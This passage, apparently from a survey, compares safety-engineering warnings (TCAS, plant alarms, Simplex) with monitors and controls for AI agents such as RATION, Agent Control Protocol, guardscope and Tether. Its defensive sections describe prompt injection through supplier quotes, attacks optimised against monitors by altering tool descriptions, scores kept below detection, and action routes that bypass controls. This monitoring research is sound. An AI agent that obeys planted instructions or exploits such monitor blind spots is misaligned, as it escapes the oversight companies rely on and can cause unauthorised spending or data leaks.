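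Other evidence is more encouraging. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets thresholds for robots on familiar tasks and then applies them to new ones. The paper acknowledges that the assumption holds only approximately on the new tasks, but reports that successful runs had similar scores on both. Ferrando also points to conformal monitors designed for changing data. These monitors still need an assumption about how large the change can be, which a company seldom knows before it installs a new model.

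Markov chains have the same weakness, because the counts describe the agents that produced the traces. SafetyDrift repeated 20 of its tasks with Claude Haiku and found nearly the same chance of moving from "mild" to "violated": 11.6% for Haiku and 11.9% for Sonnet on the same tasks. But with only 19 Haiku traces, this is weak evidence about other models. The labels also make a match more likely, because two agents that use the same tools in the same order get the same labels regardless of what they write.

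Recalibrating after every change is safest, but how long that takes depends on how often the agent completes a task. An agent that handles 20 separate tasks a day can supply 59 safe cases in about three days. An agent that closes the company's accounts once a month would need almost five years, and the company will probably have replaced the agent's model several times by then.

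## Which warning designs does safety engineering use?

A forecast learned from past traces can become inaccurate as soon as the agent changes. Aircraft and chemical plants have relied for decades on warnings that are not learned from data. These systems project the current trajectory forward and allow a fixed time for a response. Their designers pair each warning with a manoeuvre or shutdown they have tested in advance.

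### TCAS and its two warnings

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tracks aircraft near an airliner and warns its pilots of a possible collision. It is a last resort. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier layers of protection: route planning, which for example puts eastbound and westbound flights at different altitudes, and air traffic controllers' instructions. TCAS works independently of the controllers and is most active in the last minute before a possible collision.

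TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, and the replies give their distance and altitude. About once a second, it estimates the time until the closest approach, called tau. Like the time-to-collision between cars, tau is the distance divided by the closing speed, so two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a tau of 36 seconds. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude. It alerts only if the aircraft are close, or soon will be, in both distance and altitude, so traffic that will pass well overhead doesn't trigger an alert.

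The two kinds of alert are traffic advisories, which warn pilots that another aircraft may become a threat, and resolution advisories, which tell them to climb, descend, level off or keep to a certain vertical speed. A handbook from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives the value of tau at which each alert becomes possible.

| Altitude of the aircraft | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
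|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet above ground | 20 seconds | None | – |
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 300 feet |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 300 feet |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 350 feet |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 400 feet |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 600 feet |
| Above 42,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 700 feet |

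Tau fails when two aircraft converge very slowly, because they can come dangerously close while the estimated time is still long. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains the correction. If r is the distance and D a fixed safety distance, TCAS subtracts D²/r from r before dividing by the closing speed. For a resolution advisory between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, D is 0.55 nautical miles. At a closing speed of 60 knots, plain tau would reach the 25-second alert threshold at a distance of 0.42 nautical miles, while the corrected version reaches it at 0.80 nautical miles. At 600 knots, the correction only moves the alert from 4.17 to 4.24 nautical miles. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be a warning whenever less than $50 is left, however slowly the agent is spending.

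### Why one advisory informs and the other commands

When pilots get a traffic advisory, they look for the other aircraft and prepare for a resolution advisory, but they must not change course or altitude in response. According to EUROCONTROL, traffic advisories often occur when the aircraft are properly separated, so a manoeuvre could create the conflict the pilots wanted to avoid. The pilots' display is also a poor basis for a decision, because the direction it shows for the other aircraft can be wrong by up to 30 degrees and it doesn't show what the controller has told the other crew to do.

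Pilots must follow a resolution advisory at once, even if it contradicts the controller's instructions, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once they report it, the controller must stop directing them until the conflict is over.

TCAS chooses the advisory by calculating what would happen if the aircraft climbed and if it descended. It normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest advisory that gives enough. Both calculations assume that the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates the aircraft at 0.25 g.

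Suppose an aircraft in level flight at 8,000 feet gets a "climb" advisory 25 seconds before the closest approach. The pilot pulls up after five seconds and takes about three more to reach the standard climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute. The aircraft gains around 460 feet by the closest approach, which is more than the 350-foot target. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to respond, it gains only about 210 feet.

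If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units also exchange messages so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who maneuvers differently can undo this coordination. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed the controller instead of its resolution advisory, which the FAA lists as a contributing factor.

Traffic advisories are also far more common than resolution advisories. According to airline data cited by EUROCONTROL, a traffic advisory occurs about once every 14 short- and medium-haul flights and a resolution advisory about once every 3,000, a ratio of about 215 to 1. On long-haul flights the ratio is about 95 to 1. A traffic advisory is therefore nearly always wrong if treated as a prediction that a resolution advisory will follow. Airlines can tolerate this because pilots have to do little more than look out of the window. If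 pilots had to manoeuvre each time, they would leave their assigned path every couple of weeks.

### Where the assumptions of TCAS fail

TCAS projects both aircraft forward at their present speed and direction, but pilots often change these on purpose. An aircraft climbing fast towards its assigned altitude looks as if it will continue into the traffic above, because TCAS has no information about what the autopilot will do next. EUROCONTROL reports that most resolution advisories occur within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. In over two thirds of cases in Europe, the aircraft still had the required air traffic control separation when the advisory came.

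Airbus reduces these alerts with a function that responds automatically to a traffic advisory. If the autopilot is engaged and the aircraft is nearing its selected altitude, the function slows the climb or descent. This often makes a resolution advisory unnecessary, and the aircraft still reaches that altitude. The same idea would suit an agent's record limit, where an early warning could slow the agent's queries without stopping its work.

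The assumption about pilots is even weaker. In radar recordings from the busiest European airspace, pilots were following only 55% of initial resolution advisories correctly after eight seconds. In the other cases, they did not respond, or responded too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. Many newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically, with a delay of at most five seconds.

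TCAS also withholds commands where the manoeuvre would be unsafe. It gives pilots traffic advisories but no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and terrain warnings take priority over it. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, just as a spending counter would miss a purchase made outside the payment tool it monitors.

Despite these weaknesses, the TCAS logic cuts the risk of a mid-air collision to 4.9% of what it would otherwise be, according to an estimate cited by EUROCONTROL. The figure comes from models and leaves out errors in tracking other aircraft. According to Katz and colleagues, airliners now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and the rate has fallen by a factor of nearly 100 since 1970. TCAS accounts for only part of this drop, since air traffic control and pilot training also improved. TCAS also causes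 a few close encounters.

ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, replaces the single straight-line projection with a calculation over many possible movements, weighted by probability. This lets designers directly balance the risk of collision against the number of unnecessary alerts. In TCAS, a small change to one of the many if-then rules can affect both in ways that are hard to predict. The European Union (2025) accepts ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, as an alternative to the current version of TCAS.

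### Alarms and trips in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants also use two thresholds. An alarm warns an operator when a temperature, pressure or tank level is moving out of its normal range. If the operator doesn't correct it and the reading reaches a second, higher value, a separate system automatically shuts down the equipment. Engineers call this shutdown a trip.

Under the American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, an alarm must indicate a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response", as quoted in Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021). A message that a pump has started as planned may be useful, but it doesn't meet this definition.

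The standard's main method is rationalization, a review of every possible alarm. Under guidance from the standards body, ISA, reviewers determine the value that triggers each alarm, the consequence it warns of, the operator's action and the alarm's priority. Chemical Processing's *Avoid the Domino Effect* adds the time the operator has to respond and a check for whether another alarm already indicates the same problem. EEMUA 191, a British guide that Honeywell's *De-Mystifying Alarm Management Standards* covers alongside ISA-18.2, likewise calls for each alarm to have a defined response and to leave enough time for it.

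These requirements determine where the alarm has to go:

alarm point = trip point − fastest credible rate × (time for the operator to respond + time for the equipment to respond)

Suppose the level in a fuel tank rises by at most 3 centimetres a minute and the trip is set at 900 centimetres. The operator needs ten minutes to notice the alarm, find the cause and start closing a valve, which then takes two minutes to close. The level can rise 36 centimetres in those 12 minutes, so the alarm should be set at 864 centimetres or lower. Engineers set the trip in the same way, far enough below the rim for the automatic valve to close before the tank overflows.

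The alarm also has to be set above normal operating levels. If operators routinely fill the tank to 880 centimetres, an alarm at 864 will sound on every delivery. Raising it to 890 would prevent this, but the level would then reach the trip just over three minutes after the alarm. The valve needs two minutes, so the operator would have little more than one. It would be better to fill the tank less, pump more slowly or shorten the response.

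A plant alarm is simpler than TCAS because it doesn't need to measure how fast the tank is filling. The engineer assumes the fastest fill rate once, when designing the plant. The alarm therefore comes very early when the tank fills slowly, and too late if somebody installs a faster pump and forgets to lower the alarm. With a pump twice as fast, the alarm at 864 centimetres would leave six minutes instead of 12.

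### The Buncefield fire

A well-placed warning is useless if the measurement behind it is wrong. On 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London. Investigators found that the tank's gauge had stuck at around 3 a.m., so operators saw a steady level while the petrol continued to rise. The alarms that should have alerted them used the same gauge, and none sounded.

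A separate switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. The tank began to overflow at about 5:40, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00, injuring more than 40 people.

The depot therefore had more than two hours in which an operator could have closed a valve. The alarms failed because they all depended on one instrument. The trip did have its own sensor, but the staff didn't know it was out of action. A company could easily make an agent's alarms depend on one source too. If the spending alert and the policy check read the same counter, and it stops recording orders at $410, neither will react when the agent spends $600.

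The gauge at Buncefield had already stuck 14 times in a little over three months. Nothing overflowed on those occasions, so a record of spills alone would have made the depot look safe.

### Counting excursions and demands

The American Petroleum Institute's (API) *Recommended Practice 754* gives refineries and petrochemical plants a way to record such signs. It sorts safety indicators into four tiers. The first two count releases of material with serious or moderately serious consequences, and API considers them suitable for nationwide public reporting. The other two are for use inside each plant.

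Tier 3 is the closest to near-miss detection. Slides from API list four typical indicators:

- excursions beyond a safe operating limit
- demands on safety systems
- inspections or tests of tanks and pipes with unacceptable results
- smaller releases

A demand is an occasion when a safety system has to act, such as when a trip closes a valve. Tier 4 covers earlier warning signs by measuring how well the plant's management routines work, for example whether maintenance happens on time. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, defines a process safety near miss in the Tier 3 chapter of its guide to these metrics.

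An agent monitor should also count excursions and demands separately. The purchasing agent passing its warning threshold resembles an excursion, and the policy check refusing an order is a demand on that check. A month with many excursions and few demands suggests that agents or supervisors are responding to the warnings. If the two numbers are nearly equal, the warnings come too late or nobody acts on them.

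API chose to keep these counts inside the plant, which also makes sense for agents. A plant with tighter safe operating limits than another would report more excursions for the same behaviour. Two companies with different policy checks would have the same problem if they compared refusals.

### Simplex and the last recoverable moment

TCAS and plant alarms both allow time for a person. Runtime assurance does without the person. It lets a controller that nobody can fully verify run a machine, and hands control to a simpler, trusted one shortly before recovery becomes impossible. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It has three parts:

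- an advanced controller that performs well but may contain errors
- a simple safety controller that engineers have thoroughly checked
- a decision module that chooses which of them is in control

The decision module relies on the set of states from which the safety controller can still keep the machine safe. Before each command from the advanced controller, the module computes every state the machine could reach before the next check. The command goes ahead only if the safety controller could recover from all of them. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over immediately.

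This test is stricter than an ordinary policy check. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall has not yet broken a rule against collisions, but no brake can stop it in time. Barrier functions address this problem with a formula that limits how fast a system may approach a boundary, while Simplex addresses it by checking what a particular fallback can do.

The US Air Force uses the principle in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 fighter in 2014. The pilot takes the place of the advanced controller. Pilots can fly into the ground when they lose consciousness in a hard turn, become disoriented or fixate on a target. The onboard computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the path would only just clear the ground,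 the autopilot flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

A simplified calculation shows where the switching point lies. If v is the speed of descent, t the delay before the aircraft starts to pull up and a its upward acceleration, then

height needed = v·t + v²/(2a) + safety buffer

An aircraft descending at 100 metres per second, with a half-second delay and a pull-up acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, loses 50 metres during the delay and 125 while pulling up. With a 50-metre buffer, the system must act at 225 metres. A pilot who takes two seconds longer than the computer to respond would need a warning at 425 metres, because the aircraft falls another 200 metres in that time.

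Those 200 metres matter because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose. A system that intervened at 425 metres would interrupt many manoeuvres that the pilot could have completed safely. The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their requirements in an unusual order: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. The second, called the nuisance requirement, means in practice that the system should act only after a competent pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots tend to switch off safety systems that they find intrusive.

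By 2019, Auto GCAS's developers credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. Counts of lives saved are more convincing for this system than for most warnings, because an unconscious pilot diving towards the ground would almost certainly have died without it. These counts don't show how often the system activated unnecessarily.

### What a software agent can borrow

Each of these designs combines a prediction of movement with a known response time and a safe response. The purchasing agent has all three for some of its limits and none for others.

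| Boundary | Predictable approach | Known response time | Safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 a day | Yes, if the company caps the rate | Seconds for a program | Suspend the payment tool |
| 1,000 records a day | Yes, from the size and speed of queries | Seconds for a program | Pause, then finish or undo the job |
| Confirmation within 48 hours | Exact, from the clock | Hours are available | Send the confirmation |
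| Mail only inside the company | No | No time before the violation | None after delivery |

The spending limit suits the plant method best. The company caps each order at $200 but not the number of orders, so the fastest credible rate of spending is very high. The company can lower that rate by limiting how quickly its agent may spend, whereas an engineer can't change how quickly a hot liquid boils. If the company allows at most $200 in any 15 minutes and a supervisor always responds within that time, the alarm should be set at $300. Using a program that suspends the payment tool in seven seconds would hardly allow a later alarm, because a $200 order can go through in that time. The alarm could be set later only if orders were smaller.

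Response time is the weak part of these designs when the response depends on judgement. TCAS designers could assume a five-second response because pilots train for the manoeuvre, yet only about half of the responses were correct. Supervisors of agents seldom have such training. Warning the agent is faster but no more certain to work. In the ProbGuard tests, 14% of household runs were still unsafe after the monitor prompted the agent again. A traffic advisory is a useful model for these cases. Such a warning can go to someone early and often, provided that ignoring it does no harm and a second, automatic response follows if needed.

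Runtime assurance is the most useful where stopping is itself harmful, as with the agent that moves customer accounts between two databases. At 14:00 it has 380 records left. Suppose moving an account uses one record and moving it back uses another. A policy check would let the agent move 380 accounts and then refuse the next, which leaves the job half done. A Simplex-style check would look at whether the job can still be undone:

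records left ≥ accounts already moved

After 190 moves, the agent has 190 records left, which makes this the last point at which it can undo all the moves. If no more than 190 accounts remain, the agent can finish the job instead. Otherwise, a short, tested program should take over and reverse the moves. If the agent knows at the start that the job involves 400 accounts, it shouldn't begin until the limit resets.

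The same test would have prevented the agent from buying a desk top without legs, because after ordering the top it could neither afford the legs nor return the top. But to apply the test, the monitor needs information linking the two orders. Somebody also has to describe the recovery for each kind of job an agent does, whereas aircraft designers can calculate it from the laws of motion.

None of these designs works for mail without changes. The agent is always one step away from writing to a stranger, so it has no speed that could be used to calculate the time to a violation. Once a message arrives, no trusted program can take it back. A policy check that knows the company's addresses can block messages to strangers, but it misses those that are wrong even though the address is permitted, such as a salary list sent to the wrong colleague.

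The company could create a recovery period by holding each message for ten minutes before delivery. Meanwhile, the agent could do other work, and a supervisor or a second program could cancel the message. The delay helps only if one of them can recognise a mistake within ten minutes, and it would be unacceptable for urgent messages.

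## What has access control proposed besides allow and deny?

Access control, the branch of security that decides who may use which data and tools, has traditionally had no state between allowing and denying a request, such as holding an email for ten minutes before sending it. Proposals for a middle state go back at least to 2004, when the worry was that American intelligence staff could see too little information.

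### The JASON report

JASON is an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. Its December 2004 report, *Horizontal Integration*, examined how intelligence agencies control access to secrets. The Federation of American Scientists (2004), which posted a copy online, quotes the report's conclusion that the existing system of classification and clearances "is broken".

Under that system, an official gives each document a level, such as Secret, based on the damage its disclosure could cause. JASON wanted to assess the risk of each transaction instead. In a passage quoted in The Washington Times (2004), JASON points out that showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy, although the document's level is the same in both cases. The newspaper also reports the complaint that the system had no "knob" for adjusting the balance between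 security and operational needs.

JASON also questioned the usual aim of minimising risk. In an extract printed in Reason's *Open-Source National Security*, it argues that information should flow until the risk reaches the highest tolerable level. On this view, unused risk is a loss, because somebody went without information they needed. A small margin is then no concern in itself, as long as someone can stop the next step if it would go too far.

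The JASON report suggested rationing the risk with tradable tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. But Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) point out in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* that JASON gave no method for calculating that risk.

### Fuzzy multi-level security

Cheng and colleagues, who worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, supplied a method. They started from multi-level security, the formal version of the clearance rule, under which a person may read a document only if their clearance is at least as high as its sensitivity. They replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number:

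risk = value of the information × probability of a leak

In their worked example, the value rises tenfold with each level of sensitivity. The probability depends on how tempting it would be for the reader to leak the document. If s is the document's sensitivity and c the reader's clearance, then

temptation = 10^(s − c) / (11 − s)

The temptation grows quickly when the document is above the reader's clearance. It is also higher for the most sensitive documents, even when the clearance matches. An S-shaped curve turns it into a probability:

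probability of a leak = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − temptation))

The system compares the resulting risk with two boundaries. Below the soft boundary it allows access, and above the hard boundary it refuses. Suppose an organisation sets these at 10,000 and 1,000,000 units of damage. For a reader with clearance 5, the results are:

| Document's level | Temptation | Probability of a leak | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
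| 4 | 0.014 | 4.8% | 480 | Allow |
| 5 | 0.17 | 5.6% | 5,600 | Allow |
| 6 | 2 | 26.9% | 269,000 | Allow with precautions |
| 7 | 25 | Almost 100% | 10 million | Refuse |

The system lets the reader open the level 6 document, which the ordinary clearance rule would refuse, but it takes precautions, such as keeping a detailed log, running the reader's program in isolation or limiting how fast information comes out. It can also deduct the part of the risk above the soft boundary from the reader's personal risk budget, which works like a credit card limit. The level 6 document uses 259,000 units, so a reader with a budget of 600,000 could open two such documents but not a third.

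The full model also includes the chance that the reader leaks information by accident, which counts for more when the reader has little need for the information. Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that the clearance rule is a cruder guess because it treats a leak as impossible for information up to the reader's clearance level and certain for anything above it.

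However, the organisation would have to set different boundaries for different staff, which the model permits. By the same formulas, a reader with clearance 9 who opens a level 9 document creates a risk of about 76 million units. That is far above the hard boundary in this example, although the clearance rule would allow the access.

In the prototype, part of an IBM data-analysis system called System S, this flexibility applied only to people, and programs could never read above their level. An AI agent is a program that does a person's work, so it is unclear which rule should apply to it. The budget was partly an incentive, because managers would reward staff who got good results for the risk they took. Du and colleagues observe that real-world consequences don't deter agents, so for an agent the budget would only be a limit. They also report that later research on risk-based access remained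 mostly theoretical.

### Usage control and soft quotas

Fuzzy multi-level security decides whether to grant access before the reader opens the document. Usage control, a model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu developed in the early 2000s, keeps checking afterwards and can withdraw access at any time. The decision can depend on the user's rights, on conditions such as the time of day, and on duties such as confirming every hour that the access is still needed. Using a right can also reduce it, as each minute of a prepaid call reduces the credit.

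Suppose an agent may read a customer's file while that customer's complaint is open. An ordinary system checks this only once, when the agent connects at 13:00. Usage control keeps checking, and closes the connection when somebody resolves the complaint at 14:20. If the agent must also confirm its access every hour, the system could warn it at 13:50 that the next confirmation is due at 14:00, so that the connection doesn't close halfway through a job.

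A policy check on every tool call already does much of what usage control does. Usage control helps further when one permitted action lasts a long time, such as an hour-long export or a program the agent starts and leaves running. It can't take back information the agent has already read.

Disk quotas have offered a simpler middle zone for decades. On Unix and Linux systems, an administrator can give each user a soft limit on storage and a higher hard limit. The user may exceed the soft limit for a grace period, commonly a week. After that, the system blocks further storage until the user deletes enough files to get back under the soft limit. At the hard limit, it blocks further storage immediately.

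Unlike a plain warning, a soft limit takes effect even if nobody responds. Suppose the purchasing agent had a hard limit of $500 and a soft limit of $400 with a one-hour grace period. Its $80 order at 13:30 took the total to $410, so it could keep buying until 14:30. After that, the check would block any order a manager hadn't approved.

Unlike a storage user, who can delete files to get back under the limit, an agent can't take back money it has spent. The restriction on spending lasts until a manager intervenes or the budget resets, so soft limits work best for things an agent can release, such as storage or open connections.

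### Privacy odometers and filters

Research on differential privacy offers an exact comparison between measuring and blocking. Differential privacy adds random noise to a database's answers so that they would look almost the same with or without any one person's data. A number called ε limits how much the answers can reveal about that person. The privacy loss accumulates with each new answer.

Ryan Rogers and colleagues defined two ways to manage cumulative privacy loss in 2016. A privacy filter stops the analysis if the next query would exceed a budget fixed in advance. A privacy odometer reports an upper bound on the loss so far, without setting a budget, and the analyst decides whether to continue.

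If the losses are simply added, a filter and an odometer can use the same total. A hundred queries at ε = 0.01 each add up to 1.00, so a filter with a budget of 1.00 would stop there and an odometer would show 1.00. But the noise makes some losses cancel out. A tighter formula accounts for this and lowers the total to about 0.54, with roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the actual loss is higher.

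With the tighter formula, the filter and the odometer are no longer equivalent when the analyst chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. The filter only has to be right about whether the loss stays within one fixed budget, while the odometer has to be right whenever the analyst reads it, even when chance has made the loss unusually large. Rogers and colleagues proved that a filter can match the tighter formula up to a constant factor, but any valid odometer must sometimes report a somewhat larger loss.

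Measuring can require more caution than blocking. A monitor that estimates an agent's risk after every step can raise a false alarm each time. A spending limit avoids this problem because dollars add up exactly, so one counter can both track spending and stop the agent at the limit.

### RATION's rules and holds

RATION, the monitor by Du and colleagues that keeps running totals, applies JASON's idea to agents. It combines hard rules with thresholds that an agent may cross.

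Before a run begins, a language model reads the user's request and extracts hard rules from it, such as a permitted recipient or a maximum number of emails. It also assigns the request to a category, such as payments or scheduling. Past runs in that category, all without attacks, supply a list of permitted tools and three thresholds:

- the total number of tool calls
- the number of calls that change data or contact somebody outside
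- the amount of text the agent's model processes

Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs. During the run, a program without a language model checks every call. RATION blocks any call that breaks a hard rule or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would cross a threshold, RATION holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

Suppose 95% of past orders for office supplies took eight tool calls or fewer. RATION would hold the ninth call. The agent might then realise that it has been following instructions planted in a supplier's quote and drop them. But if it requests the same call again, RATION lets it through, because each hold multiplies the threshold by 1.5, raising it from 8 to 12, then 18, then 27. This keeps RATION from interrupting the agent at every step, but a persistent agent can always continue, because a hold leaves the decision to the agent, as ProbGuard's second prompt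 does.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks in which outside content contained malicious instructions.

| Test set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RATION | Tasks completed without attacks, no defence | Tasks completed without attacks, RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
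| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 80.0% |

DTap is the hardest of these, with 14 subject areas and attacks written by another AI agent. Du and colleagues ran the agent under test on GPT-5.4 for DTap. They used the older GPT-4.1 for the other three, partly so that enough attacks would succeed without a defence to make the comparison meaningful.

The thresholds contributed little to these results. Du and colleagues switched on the controls one after another in DTap's telecom tasks and in AgentDyn:

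| Controls in use | Attack success, DTap telecom | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Hard rules for single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus hard limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Plus the list of permitted tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Plus thresholds and holds | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The hard rules and the tool list account for all of the improvement in the telecom tasks and more than 90% of it in AgentDyn. The middle zone helped only in AgentDyn, so RATION is mainly evidence for blocking with rules that fit the task.

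The thresholds also interrupt some ordinary runs, because about 5% of runs exceed the 95th percentile of any one quantity. With three quantities, between 5% and 15% of runs exceed at least one threshold. With fewer than 20 past runs, the threshold for each quantity is the highest value on record. Even then, the tenth run has up to a 10% chance of exceeding it.

These interruptions may not hinder the agent much. Lowering the percentile from the 95th to the 80th should lead to more holds, yet the agent completed slightly more attack-free tasks in both settings. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't suggest that asking an agent to reconsider stops it from finishing. Attack success changed by less than half a percentage point.

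Attackers who know how RATION works can optimise their attacks against it. These attacks succeeded in up to 15.7% of telecom runs, compared with 6.4% for the original attacks. Most of the successful ones worked by changing tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut the optimised attacks' success rate to about 1%.

Another test is closer to an ordinary mistake. When a web page that the user asked for doesn't exist, some agents try other addresses that nobody authorised. Without a defence, 83.3% of runs became unsafe this way. With RATION, none did, and the agent still completed every task in which no error occurred. All the published percentages for this test are multiples of one twelfth, so the sample may have been as small as 12 runs.

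These tests record whether an attack or an unsafe act succeeded, but none measures lead time, or how many steps beforehand a hold came.

### Challenges and containments in Beyond Zero

A hold in RATION prompts the agent to reconsider. In *Beyond Zero*, Valente and Zalewski (2026), who work on security at Google's parent company, Alphabet, describe a design that can request evidence. The design covers both employees and AI agents.

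Fixed rules set a minimum that always applies. On top of them, an AI system assesses whether an action fits the work the person or agent is supposed to be doing, then allows, denies or challenges it. A challenge may require a written reason, a manager's approval for a bulk export, or a touch on a physical security key to prove that somebody is present. A more severe response, containment, removes some or all of the user's access. Some containments end when the user passes a challenge, while others last until the security team has interviewed the user and their manager.

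In one example, a system administrator starts looking up basic facts that any experienced colleague would know, then attempts many risky operations in quick succession. The system stops the next operation and asks the administrator to touch the security key. The administrator may have had permission for everything so far. Because the system responds to unfamiliar behaviour, it could reveal a stolen account that is nowhere near a numerical limit.

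The system handles simple cases immediately, using facts prepared in advance, such as who belongs to which team. More complicated patterns take longer. An investigation that takes minutes can catch an employee who opens 500% more files than colleagues do, but it would be too slow for an agent that can use up its record limit in seconds.

Some challenges also work less well on agents. A security key proves that a person is present, so the request has to go to the person responsible for the agent, who may be busy. An agent can write a reason for its request in seconds, but an agent misled by an attacker may sound just as convincing. Checking the reason would require independent facts, such as whether the agent has an open task involving that customer. Valente and Zalewski offer the design as a vision for the industry, so it still needs tests of how often it challenges people and agents needlessly.

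### A warning when refusals disappear

The *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) also has three answers: admit, escalate and deny. It calculates a risk score from an agent's earlier requests as well as the current one. In a test with 500 requests, each acceptable by itself, a check that ignored earlier requests approved all 500. The protocol approved two, began escalating at about the third request and began refusing at about the eleventh, so a supervisor would have had about eight requests' notice before the first refusal. The same rule would stop a legitimate batch of 500 payments, so a company would need another way to authorise one.

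An early version added up all of an agent's activity, so frequent harmless work in one place could lead to a wrongful refusal elsewhere. The later version prevents this by keeping a separate count for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. But each agent gets two approved requests, so 50 agents using the same resource get 100 in total. If the company cares about the total, it also needs a joint limit.

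Fernandez's most unusual proposal is to warn when requests stop triggering a boundary. The Boundary Activation Rate measures how often requests trigger it. In one experiment, the rate fell from 0.70 to zero because other constraints in the system had removed everything the boundary check would have refused. In another, the rate fell to zero because an attacker who knew the scoring formula kept every request acceptable. A monitor that tracked changes in the rate detected the shift three batches of requests before the collapse.

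A warning of this kind is hard to interpret alongside near-miss detection. If early warnings work, agents turn back before they reach the limit, and the refusal rate falls. The purchasing agent might go from ten refused orders a month to none because it has learned to check its budget first. The monitor can't distinguish this improvement from an attack or a disconnected check from the rate alone.

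The company can find out more by testing the check with hypothetical requests, as Fernandez does, without carrying them out. In the attack experiment, this test confirmed that the check could still enforce the boundary. A similar test at Buncefield might have shown that the switch at the top of the tank was not working. The test shows whether the check would refuse the agent's next forbidden request, but not why the agent has stopped making them.

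### Which actions does a control see?

Even a check that passes such a test protects only against the actions that reach it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026) measured this coverage. They classify an action as checked if it passes a control, bypassed if it takes effect without passing one, and prevented if something else blocks it, such as a closed network connection.

The paper lists 15 routes by which a model's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, ranging from no controls to one in the operating system's kernel, the core program that manages files and network connections. A basic gateway between an agent and its tool servers is certain to check only one of the 15 routes. The agent software's own permission system checks five, and a control in the kernel could check 13. Five routes go unchecked in every arrangement outside the kernel, so adding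 more controls outside it doesn't cover them.

Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 test actions, which covered four of the routes. A gateway combined with the agent software's permission system checked all seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions. ActPlane, a real kernel control, missed all seven tool calls but checked every other action except one network action. Together, the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

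The controls also have access to different information. A control in the kernel can detect that a program opened a file, but not whether the file was a customer record or which tool call the action belonged to. A control on tool calls has this information. A limit on customer records therefore needs a counter at the tool level, while a limit on network connections can use one in the kernel. An action counts as "checked" if a control received it, even if the control made the wrong decision.

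Gaps in the monitor's coverage make an agent's margin look larger than it is. If the purchasing agent can also order without its payment tool, the $90 on its counter is an upper limit on what it has left. Closing the second route would improve both the measurement and the protection. Otherwise, the company should compare the counter with its bank statement and treat any difference as a sign that the agent has a route the monitor doesn't cover.

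Another approach is to try an action out before deciding whether to allow it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each of an agent's commands in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It then uses the operating system's records to work out what the command did. If the result satisfies the policy, it makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

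In tests on two sets of programming tasks, Tether blocked every attack and raised false alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of ordinary runs. These figures cover only runs in which it could trace every action. They exclude, for example, runs that involved outside databases and attacks that broke no data-flow rule. Tether can also hold back a purchase but can't try it out first, because the seller has no disposable copy of its system to test the order on.

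## How often do AI agents come close, and do near misses predict violations?

Researchers have to go through the traces of finished runs to learn how often agents come close to breaking rules in ordinary work. Many close calls leave no refusal or error message, and trying out a command in a disposable copy shows only whether that one command would break a rule. Much of this research uses a simulated airline service whose booking tools carry out any well-formed change, including changes the airline's rules forbid. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of the failures they observed in this simulation were silent and left the final database wrong.

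### Skipped checks

Rabinovich and colleagues counted runs in which an agent made a correct change without first looking up the facts the rules depend on. Their method starts with ToolGuard, a program that uses a language model to turn written rules into code. For each tool that changes data, the code contains the lookups the rule needs and a test of the results.

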